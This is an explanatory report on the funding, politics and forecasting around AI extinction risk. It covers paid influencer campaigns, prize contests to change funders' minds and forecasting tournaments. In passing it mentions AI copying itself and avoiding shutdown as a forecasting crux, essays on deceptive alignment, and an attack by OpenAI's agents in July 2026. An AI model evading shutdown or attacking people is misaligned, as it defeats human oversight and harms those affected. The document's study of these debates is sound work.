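In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described what was probably a larger operation. Philip Dowdell traced shortened links in X posts to a tracking address that the marketing firm Urban Legend seems to use. More than 80 influencers had shared such links to articles about AI, mostly without disclosing any payment. The articles defended chip sales to China or attacked "doomers" and "woke" AI companies, and only three took a cautionary view. The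 links are good evidence of Urban Legend's involvement but don't show who hired it. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* notes that nothing conclusively connects Nvidia to the campaigns. The Midas Project publishes Model Republic, whose reporters therefore had more reason to investigate this side of the debate than their own.

Groups worried about extinction pay creators too. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel, and that episode got 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects by April 2026, and its application form mentioned a budget of $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60 percent of their output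 over eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

These payments are easier to find than Urban Legend's, since the organisations have discussed them with reporters, but viewers may still not know who funded a video. Hank Green, who made the paid SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it is silly to expect AI to kill everyone. His case suggests that a sponsor can pay for coverage of a subject without changing the presenter's mind.

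Money can raise similar doubts about journalism. Roush (2025), in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, describes a complaint by OpenAI to NBC News. The journalist who wrote an NBC story mentioning the Future of Life Institute had a fellowship from the Tarbell Center, which gets part of its money from the institute. Readers could reasonably want to know about that funding, even if the story was entirely accurate.

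No US federal rule requires people to disclose that someone paid for their political posts, and California is one of the few places that require it, as the Los Angeles Times' *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments* (2026) explains. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports on a test, unrelated to AI, in which 35 percent of the TikTok influencers NewsGuard approached agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing payment.

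Paid campaigns have not brought either side an audience close to the one Coxon's resignation posts reached. Obsolete reasonably argues that the AI industry would have a better image if it could buy that kind of attention.

### A warning from 2020

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published several years before anyone formed an AI super PAC, Critch and Krueger (2020) named four threats to discussion of extinction risk: alarmism, politicisation, secrecy about dangerous information, and association with science fiction. They thought people would be less likely to prevent extinction if they could not discuss the risk properly.

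Critch and Krueger used "alarmism" to mean the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop listening after too many unreasonable warnings. This had not happened by autumn 2026. After Coxon resigned, 64 percent of American voters told pollster David Shor's firm that AI was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival. The bigger test may come in 2031, when many readers may remember that Coxon mentioned the end of the decade but forget that he only wrote "could". They also cited research suggesting that climate scientists understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, so the fear of crying wolf can distort discussion too.

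Some advocates now welcome the association with fiction. Spartz has moved from industry news to videos that tell stories about AI taking over the world, because stories evoke what he called "the most primal caveman emotion". Such videos may reach people who would never read a technical paper, but they also make it easier to dismiss the danger as something from a film.

Critch and Krueger worried that researchers might stop sharing ideas that were too dangerous to spread. The secrecy of 2026 only partly matches that prediction, because labs also keep secrets from competitors and some discourage staff from speaking at all. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that former employees dominate a set of interviews about extinction risk because current staff face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission to take part, especially at Anthropic. Researchers in that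 position may be withholding opinions rather than dangerous ideas.

### Party lines

When Critch and Krueger wrote about politicisation, they had climate change in mind, an issue on which Americans' beliefs closely follow their party. Voters have not divided over AI in the same way. Shor reported that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after his firm reminded respondents about competition from China. This is better evidence of agreement between the parties than the 64 percent who saw a possible threat to survival. If voters were split evenly between two parties, that figure could come from 90 percent of one and 38 percent of the other. But voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance.

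The super PACs have not followed party lines either. According to a New York Times analysis cited in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, the four largest spent $28 million supporting Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting Republicans. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a split in Trump's coalition between his advisers, who mostly want faster development, and part of his base, which distrusts the companies.

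Politicians and activists are doing more to make AI risk a partisan issue. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a demand for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Weeks later, he held a summit at which lab leaders promised to police themselves. On a joint episode with Shapira, the writer Robert Wright suggested that Trump was mostly trying to avoid political damage from public concern.

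Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to what it calls the censorship industry, a partisan class that claimed to be neutral while it policed social media. It points out that some of these experts used to work on disinformation, and that the head of METR has supported open borders. Someone's view of immigration has no bearing on whether an AI model deceives its testers, but if evaluators will have a permanent place inside the labs, it is fair to ask who chooses them and whether they would treat a Republican's company like anyone else's.

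### Foreign influence

In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held an online discussion of extinction risk with Krueger, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and two Chinese experts. The Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers* objected that the Chinese guests were close to the state. One, Xue Lan, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and the other, Zeng Yi, leads an institute with ties to government policy. The article argued that only China would benefit if America slowed down, and said the Chinese Communist Party was demanding the same thing as the American advocates.

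Wright answered in an essay, "AI and the New McCarthyism", which treats such attacks as a smear by the pro-AI lobby. The accusers have a reasonable point about the guests, since listeners should know that Xue is not an independent academic. But that doesn't show that Sanders, Krueger or Tegmark was serving Beijing. Anyone who wants China and the United States to slow down together has to talk to Chinese officials, just as American negotiators talked to Soviet ones about nuclear weapons.

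The stronger objection is that China might sign an agreement and cheat, or let America slow down alone. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* calls the September proposals "unilateral disarmament". That would fairly describe a plan in which only American labs stopped. Amodei's plan would eventually include authoritarian governments, but China rejected his call to slow down. So advocates of restraint still have to explain how anyone would verify an agreement, but they don't have to prove their loyalty first.

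### Violence

The most serious accusation came after the attack on Altman's house, when Lehane and others in the industry blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". Shapira, a member of the campaign group PauseAI, said that the suspect had joined its Discord server and posted about 30 messages, and that other members had firmly rejected a suggestion to take matters into one's own hands. A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

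Much of the argument concerns a March 2023 TIME article in which Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on advanced AI, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres that violated it. Balik said that someone who mentions airstrikes is "calling for bombing stuff". Shapira replied that Yudkowsky was describing how governments would enforce a treaty, and that a treaty not backed by force would be easy to ignore.

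Shapira is right that supporting state enforcement is different from telling a private person to attack someone's home. But the accusers can have a concern without misreading the article. If millions of people hear that a named company is about to kill their children, a few may turn to violence even if every speaker condemns it. Warnings about any grave danger carry this risk, even when they are true, so the risk is a better argument for careful wording than for silence.

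Some of the violent rhetoric may not have come from advocates. Obsolete describes an investigation in which Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Two weeks before the attack, "John Doomer" answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The connection doesn't establish that anyone senior approved the post, but people who want to judge the movement by its angriest accounts first have to find out who runs them.

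## Whether minds change when people are paid or asked to engage

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity that gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Super PACs, by contrast, pay for messages their donors already agree with.

The fund expected its view of AI to guide hundreds of millions of dollars in grants, and its staff thought too few outsiders had examined that view. They also wanted to test the common explanation that good criticism is scarce because experts could easily say what is wrong with fears of AI catastrophe but don't bother to. If that were true, half a million dollars might persuade them to do it.

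### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

The fund published its own probabilities and the thresholds at which it would pay $500,000.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Prize for lowering it to | Prize for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI ruins humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

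An entry that moved either of the first two probabilities below 3 percent or above 75 percent would earn $1.5 million. The best new critique of the fund's position would earn $200,000, even if it changed nobody's mind. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the problem would admit to a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters could recommend prizes the fund had not awarded. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting events a year or two ahead.

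These thresholds slightly favoured sceptics. Moving someone from 15 percent to 7 meant cutting their estimated odds of catastrophe by a factor of about 2.3, while moving them to 35 percent meant multiplying those odds by about 3. For the largest prize, the factors were nearly 6 and 17.

Readers on the EA Forum found other problems. The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own, and one would-be entrant complained that they didn't know what he was most unsure about. Beckstead answered that he largely agreed with an analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps, and that he would change his mind if someone showed that those numbers were wrong. His answer was helpful, but it also encouraged entrants to write for him. A critic who thought the whole method was misguided had less chance of winning than one who disputed a number within it.

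Another reader pointed out that paying at a threshold gives someone with good evidence on both sides a reason to present only one, and suggested paying for every shift in proportion to its size. The reply was that small shifts rarely change any decision, so one that gets a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to the fund as one that reaches it. That justifies paying little for small shifts, but entrants would still have a reason to leave out evidence.

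The contest was also poorly designed to reach the experts it was meant to test. Entries would appear on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. The fund did not promise to read them all and relied partly on people it trusted to pick out good ones. Anyone who finds talk of AI extinction silly is unlikely to have supporters on those forums who would recommend their entry.

Nobody found out whether the contest would have worked, because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, a list of posts tagged for the contest, includes Grace's counterarguments to the case for AI risk and a sceptical essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, though the tag doesn't show that they wrote for the money.

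Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest in 2023, partly so that people who had started work for the first one would publish it. The new contest offered $225,000 in six prizes and corrected several of the first one's faults. Staff screened every entry, and posting on a forum was optional. The judges stayed anonymous so that nobody could write for one person's beliefs. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5 to 50 percent. But the rules said that the funder's published work broadly represented the panel's views, so entrants still had a fair idea of what the judges believed.

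The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists two first prizes of $50,000. One went to Quintin Pope, whose documents had helped change Turner's mind, for an essay arguing that evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly become capable and escape its training. The other went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that lenders should demand higher interest rates if people expect AI to make them rich or kill them within 30 years, because such people have less reason to save. Rates were not high, so the three inferred that investors expected neither outcome.

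The winners also included essays entitled "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe". Schukraft confirmed that the winning entries were more sceptical than the judges. A funder worried about AI risk had therefore paid for arguments that it worried too much, which counts against the idea that people in this field are only ever paid to raise alarm. But prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 are tiny compared with the funder's grants, and nobody can plan a career around winning one.

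The effect on the judges seems to have been small. When a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He didn't say which arguments had moved anyone. The judges had sometimes chosen an essay because it argued clearly for something they thought was wrong. Mowshowitz complained that hardly anyone could use all that work without knowing which arguments had impressed the judges.

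Mowshowitz had already written a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and regretted not entering it. Others thought it obvious that markets were ignoring AGI. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended the essay, arguing that investors lose money when they are wrong, so their indifference is at least some evidence. Matthew Barnett, later one of the critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubted that rates would rise at all, since excitement about AI might make people more eager to invest. This was a better discussion than most arguments about extinction get, but the participants already spent their time on the subject.

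Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000, more than any essay won, to a forecasting tournament that it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or biological threats. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for volunteers, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Participants forecast alone, then joined teams, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other.

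The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts about 2100, so they paid for persuasive explanations, accurate predictions about the next few years, and good guesses about what other participants would say about the distant future. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that when everyone is trying to be accurate, a careful reading of the evidence is a good guide to what others will conclude. On its own it would encourage herding, because it rewards people for knowing the consensus. But participants gave their own forecasts separately, so they could predict that others would say 1 percent and still answer 20 percent themselves.

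Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 percent and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, counting anything that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

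Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the discussion was spread too thin across 59 questions, and he could not get colleagues who suspected hype to look closely at recent progress. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant described a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten. Another wondered if strong team identities had made people stubborn.

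Although participants were paid, about 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts' higher estimates of risk may partly reflect who was willing to spend months discussing existential risk.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would ever embarrass them. Their evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that these believers overestimated how worried everyone else was. This explanation is plausible, but someone who honestly thinks AI will be harmless until it surpasses people and deadly afterwards would also make extreme forecasts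 only about the distant future.

Alexander did not take part in the tournament, but he changed his mind more visibly than most participants. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he describes lowering his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent because so many capable forecasters disagreed with him. The sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, had made him less inclined to lower it. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and found that they mostly stood by their forecasts.

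### Scoring the early forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172 in the tournament. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
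| AI's score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four tests aren't independent, since one wrong belief about how fast AI was improving could make all four answers wrong. Treated as a single test, they favour the experts' picture of AI progress by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour it by about 65 to 1.

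That still counts against the superforecasters, but it doesn't easily carry over to forecasts of extinction. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to advance quickly, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy so far and how likely they thought any of the long-run catastrophes were.

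More of the questions are due to be resolved in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only AI risk as the subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

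| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI outperforming people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

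The concerned participants moved five points towards the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to politicians and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4, so the shift was not necessarily due to anything the sceptics said.

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, but not a future in which AI permanently rules over a large and prosperous population. Someone could therefore give a low probability and still expect people to lose control. The two groups' answers were much closer when they were asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. One sceptic thought a 1 percent risk of most people dying and a 25 percent risk were both "too damn high", and so justified the same policies.

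Participants also looked for cruxes, here questions with answers by 2030 that would change what they thought about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that learning the answer would reduce the typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

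A crux can seem important to both sides and still do little to narrow their disagreement. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25 percent, and would raise that to 31 percent if METR made this finding and lower it to 16 percent if it did not. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent, and would raise that to 0.6 percent with the finding and lower it to zero without it. The concerned person thinks the finding 60 percent likely and the sceptic 20 percent. A positive result would widen the gap between them from about 25 points to about 30, because the concerned person's estimate would rise more, while a negative result would narrow it. On average the gap should shrink by about 3 points, but it would not shrink at all if both thought the finding equally likely.

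The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power in harmful ways or help create lethal technologies. AI's much-debated near-term effects on the economy were a weak crux for both groups. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a much stronger crux. The institute thinks this is mainly because people expect trusted colleagues to have good reasons, though it may also be easier to change one's mind when others are doing the same.

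A more basic disagreement lay behind these questions. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. No single piece of news before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

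### Debates and bets

Live debate is a much cheaper way to get opponents to engage. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark defended the claim that AI research and development poses an existential threat, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. About 67 percent of the audience agreed with the claim beforehand and 64 percent afterwards. The sceptics won because they gained votes, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

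More people may have changed their minds than a net change of three points suggests. Among 1,000 voters, that change could mean that 30 people became sceptics, or that 200 did while 170 stopped being sceptics. The vote doesn't show which arguments persuaded them or whether they still held their new opinions a week later.

Bets are more demanding, since a person who is wrong loses money. Nobody could collect winnings after extinction, but one solution is to pay the pessimist up front, so that they can use the money before then. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still existed at the start of 2030.

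But this is a loan, and its terms reveal little about people's beliefs about smaller risks. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to repay about $111 for every $100 received now, which adds roughly 1 percent a year to the interest they would have paid anyway. Credit-card debt could easily affect the terms a person accepts more than their p(doom) does. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow applied similar reasoning to whole markets, where it is also hard to separate fear of AI from everything else that affects interest rates.

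People can avoid the problem by betting on a question that will be settled while everyone is still alive. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold and an expert gave it 8.6 percent. The expert could have bet $50 against the superforecaster's $950. By their own estimates, the expert would gain about $36 on average and the superforecaster about $27, so both should have accepted. The expert would have collected in July 2025.

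Such a bet improves an argument because both people have to say exactly what they expect and by when. That is close to what Barnett and colleagues wanted from Yudkowsky and Soares, and someone commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the EA Forum offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI advancing as quickly as many there expect. But being right about the Olympiad doesn't mean a person is right about extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best questions about the near future would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement about 2100. Bets also attract people who have money to spare and enjoy betting, a group that overlaps heavily with the forecasters.

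### Whether the sceptics have heard the case

People worried about AI often say that critics haven't engaged with the arguments. The tournament couldn't really test this claim. Alexander noted that many participants had never encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months, split among a dozen other questions, was probably too little time for even a clever person to absorb them.

The adversarial collaboration is much harder to explain away. Its sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours, over twice as long as the concerned participants, and could summarise the other side's arguments well. In Trammell's model, people who find an argument weak leave, but these sceptics stayed and remained unconvinced.

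Ignorance is no longer a good explanation for their scepticism. If the case would persuade four in five sceptics who studied it properly, the chance that at least six out of 11 would remain unpersuaded would be only about 1 percent. If it would persuade half of them, the chance would be 50 percent, so the result is compatible with a fairly persuasive case. The institute also picked these people because they disagreed strongly with those concerned about the risk, so anyone easily persuaded had probably already stopped being a sceptic. None of this applies to a professor who has only read the headlines, and Krueger's old labmates may well have changed their minds because they finally looked at the arguments.

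The sceptics remained unconvinced after 80 hours, but that doesn't make them right. The concerned group heard their arguments too, and still put the risk more than a hundred times higher than the sceptics did. Stubbornness could explain the lasting disagreement, but so could a difference in how far people trust long chains of reasoning.

The sceptics said that seeing AI systems do dangerous things would change their minds. In 2023 they had few examples to consider. After the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would probably reveal more than giving them another 80 hours of reading.
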